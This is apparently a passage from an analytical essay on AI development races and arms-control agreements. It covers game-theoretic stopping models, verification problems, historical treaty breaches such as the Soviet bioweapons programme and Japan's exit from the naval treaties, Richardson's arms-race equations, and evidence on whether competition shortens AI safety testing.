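Fudenberg and Koh reach the opposite conclusion for such a market. In their pacing strategy, the leader waits while the laggard goes at full speed. If the laggard slowed down, the leader would have to wait longer for it to catch up and would have less reason to wait. The race in their model has no finish line, so the laggard always gains by catching up.

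A laggard's case for pausing therefore depends on it knowing it has lost, gaining nothing from coming second, and thinking an AI catastrophe would be worse than the leader's victory. A laggard that fears permanent domination by the leader may not think the catastrophe would be worse. One person who had made the argument online mostly gave it up in May 2026, reasoning that AI progress may be too uneven for anyone to be sure who has lost, and that a short pause probably wouldn't make the leader's system safe. The smaller AI companies that objected to a freeze in September 2026 also don't think they have lost.

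## Can a breach be seen and answered in time?

The threat of retaliation deters a breach only if the others learn of it soon enough. The calculation for the repeated prisoner's dilemma in the opening section assumed that they learn of it after one round. If a party can race in secret for m rounds, it gets T in each of those rounds and P in every later one, so holding is at least as good only if

dᵐ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

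With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the right-hand side is 0.5. A party with a discount factor of 0.8 complies if the others notice a breach within three rounds (0.8³ is 0.51), but defects if they take four (0.8⁴ is 0.41).

Slow detection also discourages a party that wants to stop, because its rival can't follow a stop it hasn't noticed. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows when this keeps a race going.

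### When each firm sees the other stop

In their model, two firms advance at the same speed until they decide to stop, and a firm that has stopped can't start again. As in the pacing model from the previous section, a rival's progress lowers a firm's profits and a disaster would end them permanently, but this model has no safety research that could make progress safe. The risk of disaster depends on the frontier, the level of the more advanced firm, and either grows or stays constant as the frontier advances. Once both firms have stopped, the risk disappears and they keep earning from what they have built.

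A firm deciding whether to continue weighs how fast further progress would raise its profits against the risk of disaster. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the frontier always ends up between two limits.

The upper limit is the point at which a firm would stop if it always wrongly believed that its rival was about to stop. Such a firm overestimates what it gains by continuing, because it ignores the profits it will lose as its rival advances too. Once the risk outweighs even this inflated gain, a firm whose rival really has stopped has no reason to go on. If either firm stops at this point, the other sees it and stops too, so neither gains by going further.

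The lower limit is the point at which a monopolist, a firm whose rival never advanced, would stop. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a rival's progress never weakens a firm's incentive to advance, relative to its profits, and may strengthen it. The last firm to stop therefore has at least as much reason to continue as the monopolist.

In one example, better technology makes the market worth 30 percent more a year to a firm, and a firm level with its rival gains another 50 percent a year by taking the rival's customers. The risk of disaster starts at 20 percent a year and grows by 40 percent a year, with all rates compounding continuously. The formulas then put the lower limit on the stopping time at 1.9 years and the upper limit at 3.5. The chance of disaster is 44 percent by the lower limit and 78 percent by the upper. If the two firms split the market evenly whatever they did, they would stop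 after one year, with a 22 percent chance of disaster by then. A race can therefore be very dangerous even with perfect observation.

### When the news is late

Suppose a firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay. Until then, the firm that stopped loses ground, and the danger continues because the other firm is still advancing. If the delay is long enough, a firm never benefits from stopping alone, so it is an equilibrium for both to race forever, which is certain to end in disaster. There may still be other equilibria in which both firms stop.

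The greater the danger, the longer the delay must be for endless racing to be an equilibrium. Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profits by 50 percent a year, its rival's lowers them by 25 percent, and both firms discount the future by 10 percent. At a constant risk of 100 percent a year, which means that disaster strikes after one year on average, the average delay must be more than 15 years. At a risk of 55 percent, it must be more than six years, or more than two if firms discount by 30 percent instead of 10. In the pacing model, too, greater danger let firms tolerate a longer lag. If the risk is below 50 percent, a firm would keep going even if it knew its rival had stopped, so transparency wouldn't help.

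When detection is fast, firms may still race a little past the upper limit, because each would rather stop second. But a shorter delay reduces the gain from stopping second, so the average overshoot is smaller too.

### Three zones of trust

So far, each firm knows that the other will stop if stopping is in its interest. Fudenberg and Koh then allow for the possibility that the rival is a firm that never stops, whatever happens. With the 10 percent discount rate, a risk of 100 percent a year and an average delay of two years, their formulas give these zones:

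| Chance that the rival is willing to stop | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|
| Below 9% | Neither firm ever stops |
| 9% to 17% | Two willing firms may both stop at once, or may both race for ever |
| Above 17% | Two willing firms can still both stop at once, and racing for ever becomes less likely as trust rises |

If each firm thinks the other is 50 percent likely to be willing to stop, the chance that two willing firms race forever is at most about 4 percent. The thresholds are low because the danger is extreme. If the risk is 55 percent a year, the middle zone disappears, and every equilibrium is a race to disaster unless each firm thinks the other is at least 44 percent likely to be willing to stop.

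Better detection can make restraint harder. Suppose trust is 8 percent and the risk is again 100 percent a year. Two willing firms can both stop on an agreed date if news takes three years on average, but not if it takes one. Each is tempted to keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped. When news is slow, waiting for that proof means years of extra danger, so each firm does better to stop on the agreed date. Faster news reduces the danger of waiting, so both firms wait. Stopping first becomes the better choice only when the average delay falls below about six months, because a willing rival will then follow quickly.

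This is a reason to be careful with partial improvements in monitoring, but the effect occurs only within a narrow range of trust levels. The range is about 7 to 12 percent in this example, and about 53 to 57 percent at a risk of 55 percent a year.

Two assumptions fit AI poorly: that stopping is permanent, and that the danger ends once everyone has stopped. A company that pauses can resume, and Fudenberg and Koh note that threats to resume could support either an earlier stop or a longer race. The danger may also persist after everyone has stopped, for instance because existing models are still in use. In that case, a severe but constant risk doesn't restrain anyone, since stopping wouldn't reduce it, and firms that already face a high risk have less to lose by adding to it.

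### Why states don't simply let each other look

Inspections could reveal a breach sooner, but states seldom agree to them. One reason, according to Coe and Vaynman (2019) in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, is that inspectors who see enough to catch cheating may also see things that would help their government win a war. Fear of secret cheating can't be the full explanation, they argue, because a state can prove that it isn't arming by giving its rival enough access.

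In their model, one state might arm and another watches it. Let a be the chance that a secret arms programme succeeds in a given round, and τ the chance that monitoring reveals an attempt that hasn't succeeded yet. The deal creates a value w, successful arming gains g, and an attempt costs f. Leaving out discounting, the watched state complies if

[a + (1 − a)τ] × w ≥ ag − f.

The left side is the expected loss of the deal's benefits, and the right side is the expected gain from cheating. With w = 2, g = 6 and f = 0.1, monitoring has to catch 17 percent of attempts if a is 10 percent, but 79 percent if a is 30 percent. Weapons that a state can build quickly therefore need much closer monitoring.

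Monitoring must also be safe for the watched state. If it exposes too many of that state's weaknesses, the watching state may do better by attacking or arming than by keeping the deal. Sometimes no level of access is both revealing enough and safe enough, so no deal is possible. Coe and Vaynman find that if monitoring carried no such risk, a deal would always be possible, even if one side could arm fast and the other could respond only slowly. With perfect monitoring, the watching state would learn of a breach at once and be no worse off than if there had never been a deal.

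Coe and Vaynman's most striking example is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and sites of the security service that protected him. The United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman think the two countries would have avoided the war without this conflict between transparency and security. That is hard to establish, but recordings of Saddam's meetings show officials discussing the danger inspections posed to the regime.

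Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not aircraft or armies. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies could monitor construction. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production, and only inspectors could have kept track of them. Britain refused inspections partly because they would have shown France how poorly equipped Britain was to protect it against Germany, as promised.

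Coe and Vaynman's cases, which also include the Cold War, account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries. That figure measures the size of these arms races, not the share that inspections could have prevented. But the cases show the same obstacle in very different settings.

### A breach that stayed hidden

In November 1969 the United States announced that it was ending its offensive biological weapons programme. Britain, which had also given up such weapons, proposed a treaty to ban them. As Leitenberg recounts in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, Soviet leaders at first opposed the idea, changed their position in 1971, and then negotiated the final text with the Americans. The Biological Weapons Convention, which did not provide for inspections, opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975.

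Soviet leaders decided to expand their own programme at about the time they came to accept the treaty. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia*, dates the decision to between 1969 and 1971 and the start of the new programme to about 1972. Its aim was to use genetic engineering to make bacteria and viruses better suited to war than natural strains. One branch, codenamed Ferment, worked on weapons against people, and another, Ekology, on weapons against animals and crops.

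The Soviet motives were mixed. Zilinskas points to the foreign threats Soviet leaders saw and to biologists who stressed the military uses of genetic engineering to get the field established in the Soviet Union, where science was backward. Fear of American cheating may also have contributed. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the United States ran a deception campaign in the late 1960s that falsely suggested it had a secret programme of its own. This may have strengthened an existing Soviet belief that the Americans had never ended their programme.

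Most of the new work took place under Biopreparat, an organisation founded in 1974 that posed as a pharmaceutical enterprise. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts nearly 50 institutes and factories under civilian cover, plus five military facilities. Even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to know about the highest-level decisions.

The first public sign of the breach was an accident in 1979, when anthrax killed at least 68 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, notes that a military biological weapons facility stood just upwind of the affected neighbourhood. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. In 1980 the Carter administration said that people had been exposed to a lethal biological agent, and the Reagan administration later based its yearly accusation that Moscow was violating the treaty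 mainly on the outbreak. But the Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that some American allies and independent experts thought the evidence was thin. Russian and American researchers later traced the outbreak to the military facility after interviewing survivors for two years and gaining access to Russian health records (The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab*).

The West learned the size of the Soviet biological weapons programme only when insiders left. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's leading institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989 and described an effort about ten times larger than Western intelligence had suspected. A second senior scientist, Kanatjan Alibekov, reached the United States in 1992 and confirmed Pasechnik's account. That year President Yeltsin publicly admitted that the programme had violated the Biological Weapons Convention and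 ordered it to stop. After Vladimir Putin became president, Russian officials went back to claiming that it had been purely defensive. Foreigners still can't enter the military institutes, so outsiders can't be sure that all the work has ended.

Pasechnik defected more than 14 years after the treaty took effect. Foreign governments had suspected a breach for most of that time but lacked proof that would convince others.

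### A treaty with working inspections

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which eliminated American and Soviet land-based intermediate-range missiles, shows how inspections can work. The missiles were small and travelled on mobile launchers, often at night, so satellites couldn't monitor them reliably. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", but the Soviet Union refused. American officials eventually realised that they couldn't accept their own proposal either, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into their most sensitive factories.

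In the second round, American negotiators asked for access to only one Soviet missile factory. They also devised a sensor that could detect banned missiles leaving the factory without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Soviet leaders concluded that their generals were resisting inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military strength. Both sides knew that some violations might go undetected, but they expected to catch enough to make cheating unattractive.

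Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty ended in 2001. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of developing a banned missile and testing it after the inspections had ended.

### What outsiders can see of AI development

As of late 2026, no treaty gives inspectors access to AI training. Other governments and the public depend on satellite images, trade records, leaks, intelligence and what developers choose to disclose.

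| | Often visible from outside | Usually hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Computing hardware | Large data centres and their power supply; sales by the few makers of advanced chips | Chips bought through intermediaries or spread over many small sites |
| Training runs | Developers' announcements; sometimes a site's power use | When a run starts, how large it is, and whether the chips are training a model or serving customers |
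| Internal models | Little until release, apart from leaks and voluntary reports | What the model can do and how much it speeds up the developer's own research |

A large data centre, like a battleship, takes a long time to build and is hard to hide. But the chips inside can quickly switch from permitted to forbidden work, as aircraft factories could between the wars. Outsiders can therefore check a limit on new data centres much more easily than a limit on training. If a developer says it is delaying a model, outsiders may have no other evidence that it is.

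Close inspection would again reveal too much, because an inspector who could examine a model and its training methods would be well placed to steal both. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a possible solution in which a secure processor attached to each AI chip would report on the chip's work in a way that others could verify. Much like the missile sensor, it could in principle confirm that a training run stayed within an agreed limit and reveal nothing else. If rival blocs didn't trust each other's hardware, each could contribute its own overlapping component.

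An international body would oversee production and keep a register of chip factories, relevant chips and data centres, while intelligence agencies looked for secret stockpiles. Random testing would make large-scale tampering risky. If testers examined one device in every thousand, they would have a 63 percent chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised devices at that stage. But one compromised device might be enough to copy a powerful model out of the system, and small amounts of unregistered computing power would probably remain. The plan is better suited to catching a large secret training run than to stopping the misuse of a stolen model.

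Aarne and Petrie think that a basic version could expand fairly quickly, but that high assurance would take time. Until states have tested such devices against each other's best attempts to defeat them, nobody will know how far a government would rely on their reports.

### How much head start a breach gives

The others stay at the permitted pace until they have noticed the breach, agreed on a response and returned to full speed. If progress is proportional to speed, the cheat's head start is

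(cheat's speed − permitted speed) × (detection lag + response time).

The table assumes a response time of three months and gives the head start in months of full-speed progress. Nobody has measured detection lags for AI, so the lags here are assumptions chosen to show how the types of agreement differ.

| Type of breach | Cheat's speed | Permitted speed | Detection lag | Head start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
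| Training in known data centres during a full stop | 100% | 0% | 2 months | 5 months |
| Training at full speed during a slowdown | 100% | 50% | 6 months | 4.5 months |
| Training on hidden chips during a full stop | 20% | 0% | 24 months | 5.4 months |

Under a complete halt, a cheat gains more from each month it goes unnoticed, but compliance is easier to check because any large training run is a breach. During a slowdown, inspectors have to tell half speed from full speed, which may take longer. A cheat that relies on hidden chips starts slowly but may be able to keep using them for years.

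Other agreements leave less to gain from cheating. If developers only agree to postpone a training run by three months, one that starts immediately gets at most three months ahead, because the others start when the delay ends. Breaking an agreement that bans releasing models but allows developing them gives no technical lead. Rivals can see a public release immediately, and those with similar models ready can follow. But such a ban does nothing about the dangers of models that developers use internally.

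Responding quickly matters as much as detecting the breach early. If the honest parties had dismantled their data centres and needed two years to rebuild them, the head start from hidden chips would rise from 5.4 to 9.6 months. Coe and Vaynman's finding that perfect monitoring always makes a deal possible doesn't apply here, because complying with the deal has slowed the response. An agreement that leaves data centres intact but idle allows faster retaliation, but also makes it easier to start cheating.

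The value of a head start depends on the contest. The Soviet Union's long secret effort never gave it a decisive advantage, but a lead of a few months could matter a great deal if AI systems were rapidly improving their successors.

Governments may also be slow to act on what they know. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to call out violations and keeps honouring agreements long after its opponents have stopped, to protect the negotiating process. The Soviet case fits this only in part, because two administrations did accuse Moscow publicly, but others doubted the evidence. If the parties to an AI agreement spent a year arguing over whether a breach had happened, the head start in the first row of the table would grow from 5 to 17 months.

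## What one defection sets off

A party that defects gains a head start, but the others' response can do more damage than the defection, because each side's build-up gives the other a reason to build more. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist, began modeling this process with equations during the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, describes Richardson's equations and game theory as the two main tools for understanding arms races.

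### How one side's increase comes back

Let x and y be the levels of arms in two countries. Richardson described how fast each level changes:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left side of the first equation is the rate at which the first country's arms, x, grow. This rate rises with the rival's arms, y, and the constant k is how strongly the country reacts to them. The rate falls as the country's own arms become a burden, and the constant a is the strength of this "fatigue". The constant g stands for grievance, meaning everything that makes the country arm regardless of what its rival has. In the second equation, l, b and h play the same roles for the rival.

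Both levels settle down if

ab > kl,

which means that fatigue on the two sides, multiplied together, outweighs their reactions. Setting both rates of change to zero gives the levels at which they settle:

x = (bg + kh) / (ab − kl) and y = (ah + lg) / (ab − kl).

With a = b = 1, k = l = 0.5 and g = h = 1, each country settles at 2 units of arms. If the first country then abandons a policy of restraint, so that g rises to 2, it settles at 3.33 and its rival at 2.67. Their combined arms rise by two units, twice as much as if the rival hadn't reacted, and the first country's lead is only 0.67.

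The stronger the reactions, the worse this gets:

| k and l | First country's arms rise by | Rival's arms rise by | Total increase | First country's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 0.8 | 2.78 | 2.22 | 5 | 0.56 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 4.74 | 10 | 0.53 |

In the last row, the two countries together hold ten extra units of arms so that one can lead the other by about half a unit.

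With k = l = 1.1, kl is 1.21, which is more than ab, so there is no stable level. If g and h are 1 and two countries each start at 2, both levels reach about 23 after ten years and keep growing.

Countries that react strongly to each other can still show restraint if they bear each other some goodwill, which makes g and h negative. With k = l = 1.1 and g = h = −0.2, both can stay at 2 indefinitely. But if one of them goes up to 2.2, even briefly, both start to climb, slowly at first and then without limit. If one goes down to 1.8 instead, both eventually disarm. A single defection matters most in this case, because it can start a race without any change in the countries' motives.

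A third country can also upset a stable pair, as Smith notes. Suppose each country has a fatigue of 1 and reacts to each rival with a strength of 0.6. Any two of them would settle down, since 0.6 is less than 1. With three, each country reacts to two rivals with a combined strength of 1.2, which is more than 1, so arms grow without limit. Two leading powers in a stable balance may therefore end up in a race if a third joins.

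### How far to trust the equations

Some governments have followed rules much like Richardson's. Before the First World War, Britain aimed for a fleet as large as the next two navies combined. In 1908 Lord Esher, a courtier and military lobbyist, went further and demanded two British ships for every German one (Mahnken, Maiolo and Stevenson, *Arms Races in International Politics*, 2016). If Britain had followed Esher's rule exactly, the race could have stabilized only if Germany had added less than half a ship for each British one.

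The model's main weakness is that countries in it don't make choices or look ahead. Richardson called the equations a description of "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Each country reacts to its rival's current arms without considering how the rival will respond, whereas real governments do. In 1907 Admiral Eduard Capelle, an adviser to the German navy secretary, warned against building battleships faster because the world would blame Germany for starting an arms race. The naval race sped up anyway, but in other cases the prospect of a response may be enough to prevent a breach.

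The equations also fit the data less well than their fame suggests. Richardson tested them on the military spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914, and he took its exponential growth as support. But spending can also grow exponentially because domestic arms industries push for it, or because both sides are responding to a third country. Smith reports that most surveys of later research find limited evidence of stable reactions of this kind. India and Pakistan fitted the pattern fairly well from 1962 to 1997, but it seems to have broken down at about the time both became nuclear powers. The results also depend on how researchers measure arms and what other factors they include.

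For AI, nobody knows the value of k, or even whether x should stand for computing power, spending or capability, so the equations can't predict how large an AI race would become. They do show that the damage depends on the strength of the reaction as well as the size of the breach.

### Japan leaves the naval treaties

The collapse of naval arms control in the 1930s shows what can happen when a country openly leaves a treaty. In the Washington treaty of 1922, the United States and Britain each limited their battleships and other large warships to a total of 525,000 tons, and Japan accepted 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. France and Italy accepted lower limits. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons, and with few exceptions the powers stopped building them. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, limited the smaller warships of the three largest navies and extended the halt in battleship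 building to the end of 1936.

Many Japanese officers resented the lower ratio. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who negotiated it, had accepted it because he thought Japan couldn't afford to race the United States. By the early 1930s his opponents dominated the navy, and in talks in 1934 Japan demanded equality. The Americans and British refused. On 29 December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice that the Washington treaty required, and in January 1936 it walked out of another conference. The limits expired at the end of that year.

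Britain began two battleships the next day, 1 January 1937. The United States began one in October, its first since before the 1922 treaty. In November Japan began the *Yamato*, which at about 64,000 tons was nearly twice the old limit, and kept its size secret. When the Americans, British and French asked in early 1938 whether Japan was exceeding the old limits, it refused to say, and they raised their own limit to 45,000 tons. The US Congress enlarged the navy by about 20 percent in May 1938 and by about another 70 percent in July 1940.

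Not all of this resulted from the exit, which partly revealed a rivalry that already existed. Japanese designers began work on the *Yamato* in the autumn of 1934, before Japan gave notice. Congress had voted in March 1934 to build the American fleet up to the treaty limits, and Japan's invasion of Manchuria in 1931 had already damaged trust. Britain also had to consider new German and Italian ships, and the huge American expansion of 1940 came weeks after the fall of France.

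But the treaty limits had contained that rivalry until the end of 1936. American building under the 1934 law stayed within them, and a ship like the *Yamato* would have been a flagrant violation. Once Japan left, the others had to plan for ships of unknown size, so its exit probably did more to make the race larger and more secretive than to start it. In Richardson's terms, Japan's grievance was already high, and the treaty had stopped its arms from rising to match.

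The exit also hurt Japan. The treaty had held the United States, a much richer country, to five tons for every three of Japan's. Without it, the United States could build as much as its shipyards allowed, which was the danger Katō had seen.

### Do arms races lead to war?

Lord Grey, Britain's foreign secretary in 1914, later wrote that "great armaments lead inevitably to war". Richardson cited him and interpreted unlimited growth in his own equations as leading to war, although the equations don't include a decision to fight. A critic suggested that bankruptcy was the more natural outcome.

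In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace tried to test the claim on 99 serious disputes between major powers. He multiplied the two sides' rates of military growth before each dispute and counted a high result as an arms race. In his data, 82 percent of the disputes that followed an arms race ended in war, compared with 4 percent of the others.

Diehl (1983), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, criticised the way Wallace had coded his cases and tried to replicate the finding. Wallace's measure could count a build-up by one side alone as a race. He had also split the world wars into many pairs of countries, so that a few large wars supplied most of his evidence. When Diehl corrected for such problems, most of the effect disappeared. Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, then tried different measures of arms races on different sets of disputes, and found a positive link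 in all of them. One of her comparisons, which uses Diehl's measure, appears in the last row:

| Study | Disputes that became wars after an arms race | Disputes that became wars without one |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

The difference in Diehl's row could easily be due to chance. If there were no connection, a difference as large as the one in Sample's row would arise only about three times in ten thousand. Sample also found that many pairs of countries that Wallace and Diehl had counted as racing without going to war were at war within five years.

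Grey was clearly wrong that arming leads "inevitably" to war. In Sample's comparison, nearly three-quarters of the disputes that followed an arms race did not become wars, and more than half of the wars had no arms race before them. The figures also don't support the old advice that preparing for war preserves peace. Most likely, disputes are more dangerous between countries in an arms race than between countries that aren't.

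That doesn't show that the race itself makes it dangerous. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, called for research into whether the link is direct, indirect or spurious. Two countries that claim the same province, for example, may both arm and fight because of that dispute, in which case stopping the race wouldn't prevent the war.

In some cases an arms race can plausibly lead directly to war, because the side that is losing may decide to fight before its position gets worse. History News Network's *Do Arms Races Cause Wars?* describes how the other powers sped up their arms programmes after the Munich agreement of 1938. By 1939 Hitler accepted that his position would weaken with time because his rivals had more resources, and he decided to risk a general war. Japan's leaders were in a similar position after the United States ordered new ships in 1940,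 because their fleet would never again be as strong relative to the American one as it was in 1941.

### Races that are a mistake and races that aren't

Glaser (2004), in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, thinks the main question is whether arming was the state's best policy, and that the usual debate misses it. If a state's situation requires a build-up, arming is the right choice even if it might provoke a war, because the alternatives are worse. The dangerous races are those in which a state arms when its situation doesn't call for it, making itself less secure and war more likely than necessary.

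A single arms race can include both mistaken and sound decisions. Japan's exit looks like a mistake, because it freed a stronger rival from its limits. The American build-up that followed looks like a sound response to a power that was invading its neighbours and hiding the size of its ships. Comparisons of how often races precede wars don't separate the two kinds of decision, so a party that has just discovered a breach can't use them to decide whether to respond.

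Writers on AGI also disagree over Glaser's question. Those who want the United States to race think its situation requires racing, while *Against racing to AGI* and Katzke and Futerman argue that a race would leave even the winner less secure. If the second view is right, a country that answers a rival's breach by racing may be following the rival's mistake with its own. Sabotage, sanctions or a shorter, limited build-up might serve it better.

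### Does competition shorten AI safety testing?

AI developers can respond to a rival by taking less care as well as by building more. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, a race could leave less time and money for learning how to control advanced systems. It could also encourage secrecy, which makes public debate harder, and discourage American and Chinese researchers from working together on safety.

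All of this is plausible, but it rests on argument rather than measurement. *Against racing to AGI* states that its case depends on the assumption that racing means giving up some safety for speed. One of the works it cites in support, Armstrong and colleagues' model, itself assumes that trade-off.

Some direct evidence comes from OpenAI. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had given staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models for dangerous abilities, compared with six months for GPT-4. People familiar with the process blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. The same month, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, said it had tested OpenAI's o3 model in a relatively short time.

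These accounts make it fairly clear that testing time fell. The evidence that competition was the reason is weaker, because it comes from what unnamed insiders told a newspaper. The accounts also don't show how much worse the shorter tests were, and they cover only one company in one spring, several generations of models ago.

The evidence on weakened commitments is similarly mixed. OpenAI's safety framework, as revised in April 2025, allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but the existence of this clause doesn't show that OpenAI has used it. OpenAI also reportedly failed to give its long-term safety team the 20 percent of computing power it had promised, and disbanded the team in 2024. The reports don't establish that a rival's behaviour caused OpenAI to break that promise.

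Governments can also weaken safety work for unrelated reasons. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, the US government's cost-cutting drive of early 2025 targeted most federal employees working on AI, including those working on safety. The Trump administration cites foreign competition when it argues against regulation, but a government that dislikes regulation for other reasons would also find that argument useful. The administration's use of it is therefore weak evidence of how much competition matters.

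A better study would compare testing times across many releases to see whether they shrink when a rival is about to launch, but companies don't publish these times consistently enough. Even a clear result would describe only ordinary competition. No agreement to hold back was in force among AI developers in 2025, so none of this evidence shows what happens when somebody breaks one.

### Who bears the harm

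The parties that held back can fall behind the defector, then lose more ground by staying within limits it has dropped. After Japan walked out in 1936, Britain, France and the United States signed a new treaty that limited battleship guns to 14 inches, or 16 inches if Japan had not agreed to the lower limit by April 1937. Britain needed ships urgently, so it ordered 14-inch guns for its new battleships without waiting for Japan's answer. The United States waited and fitted 16-inch guns. Japan's *Yamato* had 18-inch guns. An AI developer that has designed its next model to fit an agreed limit could likewise find it slow and expensive to change the design.

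A defection can also harm countries that have no say in the breach or the response. Smith lists wasted resources and the threat to other states among the usual reasons for worrying about arms races. Taiwan would be especially exposed in an AI race because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and its disputed status already raises fears of a war between China and the United States. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* predicts that a race would make such a war more likely. If a race led to a loss of control over AI, countries that had never tried to build it would suffer along with those that had.

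A breach makes later agreements harder to reach because they depend on trust. In the stag hunt from the opening section, a party needs to be 67 percent confident that the other will hold before it will hold itself. If a breach lowers that confidence from 75 to 60 percent, the party will refuse a new agreement that it would have accepted before. In the Kydd model, reassuring gestures also become harder to get right as trust falls.

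How much trust a defection destroys probably depends on how the party leaves. Japan gave the two years' notice that the Washington Naval Treaty required, which allowed the others to write a replacement with an escape clause. The Soviet biological weapons programme did more lasting damage because outsiders who had been deceived for years could not be sure afterwards that the work had stopped.

A breach can occasionally lead to a stronger agreement. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme while subject to international safeguards. In 1997 the International Atomic Energy Agency approved a model agreement that gives inspectors wider access in the countries that adopt it. But this reform was possible because Iraq had been caught before it had a bomb, and by states strong enough to act.

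## What simple games and experiments show, and what they teach

Japan left the naval treaties only once, so nobody can find out what would have happened if its rivals had been poorer or slower to react. Researchers can turn this kind of choice into a game, repeat it with hundreds of players, and change one condition at a time. Teachers and campaigners use similar games to show an audience why restraint is hard to keep up. A game can do one of these jobs well and the other badly. If all the players know they aren't supposed to defect, the game may still start a good discussion, but it measures little except their wish to behave well.

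### People in a laboratory race

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han ran the experiment closest to an AI race and published it in July 2026 as *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They paired strangers online and told each to act as a company competing for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward 1 step, while Unsafe moved the player 1.5 steps and earned more points that round. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one.

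The player in front at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, times a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version of the game. The loser kept the small earnings from each round and faced no risk.

These rules make a little cheating very attractive. In a race of nine rounds, the average length the rules imply, with a maximum risk of 90 percent, two players who are always safe get 59 points each. If one of them chooses Unsafe just once, that player wins by half a step with only a 10 percent chance of a setback, and can expect about 99 points. If both are always unsafe, each can expect about 7 points.

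Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions before collecting data. They expected people to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They also expected people's general attitude to risk, measured beforehand with a choice between gambles, to predict how they played. But people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time at both risk levels, and their general attitude to risk made no clear difference.

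The researchers then added the version with a maximum risk of 10 percent, in which people chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. The difference from the other two versions is barely significant in a direct comparison and not significant after adjusting for the players' age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk. People may respond to a large change in risk, but the experiment is weak evidence even for that.

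The findings behind the paper's title came from a search for other patterns after the predictions failed. The main analysis covers 2,888 choices that 338 participants made from the second round onwards. Its coefficients measure how much each factor changes the odds of choosing Unsafe. The last column shows the effect on a player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time.

| Factor | Coefficient | p-value | Chance of Unsafe rises or falls from 50% to |
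|---|---|---|---|
| The opponent's last move was Unsafe (the player's own was Safe) | 0.607 | 0.002 | 65% |
| The player is one step further ahead (both last moves were Safe) | −0.296 | 0.048 | 43% |
| The player's first move of the game was Unsafe | 0.217 | between 0.05 and 0.1 | 55% |

The reaction to the opponent's last move is the best supported of these, since it appears in every version of the main analysis. But it is less than half as strong (coefficient 0.282, p just above 0.05) in the statistical model that Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered, which allows for some pairs playing less safely than others throughout. Part of the apparent reaction may therefore come from two players settling into the same habit rather than from one responding to the other.

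The evidence that falling behind makes people less safe is much weaker. The effect is significant only when both players have just chosen Safe, and only if the analysis accounts for the first move. For a player who has just chosen Unsafe, being ahead is instead estimated to go with more unsafe play. If the analysis doesn't separate these situations, position has no clear effect. The paper's title therefore claims more than its data show, although the idea is plausible and a new experiment could test it properly.

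The experiment also can't show whether the risk of a shared catastrophe holds people back, because a reckless winner in this game can ruin only itself. The players had not agreed to be safe, so nobody who chose Unsafe was breaking a promise.

### When everyone loses together

In *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change*, Milinski and colleagues (2008) studied a shared danger more directly. They gave students €40 each and put them in groups of six. In each of ten rounds, a student could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the group paid in at least €120, everyone kept the rest of their money. If it fell short, they had a 90, 50 or 10 percent chance of losing what they had left.

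Reaching the target meant an average payment of €20 per student, so the value of doing it depended on the danger:

| Chance of losing everything | Each keeps if all pay €20 | Each can expect if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
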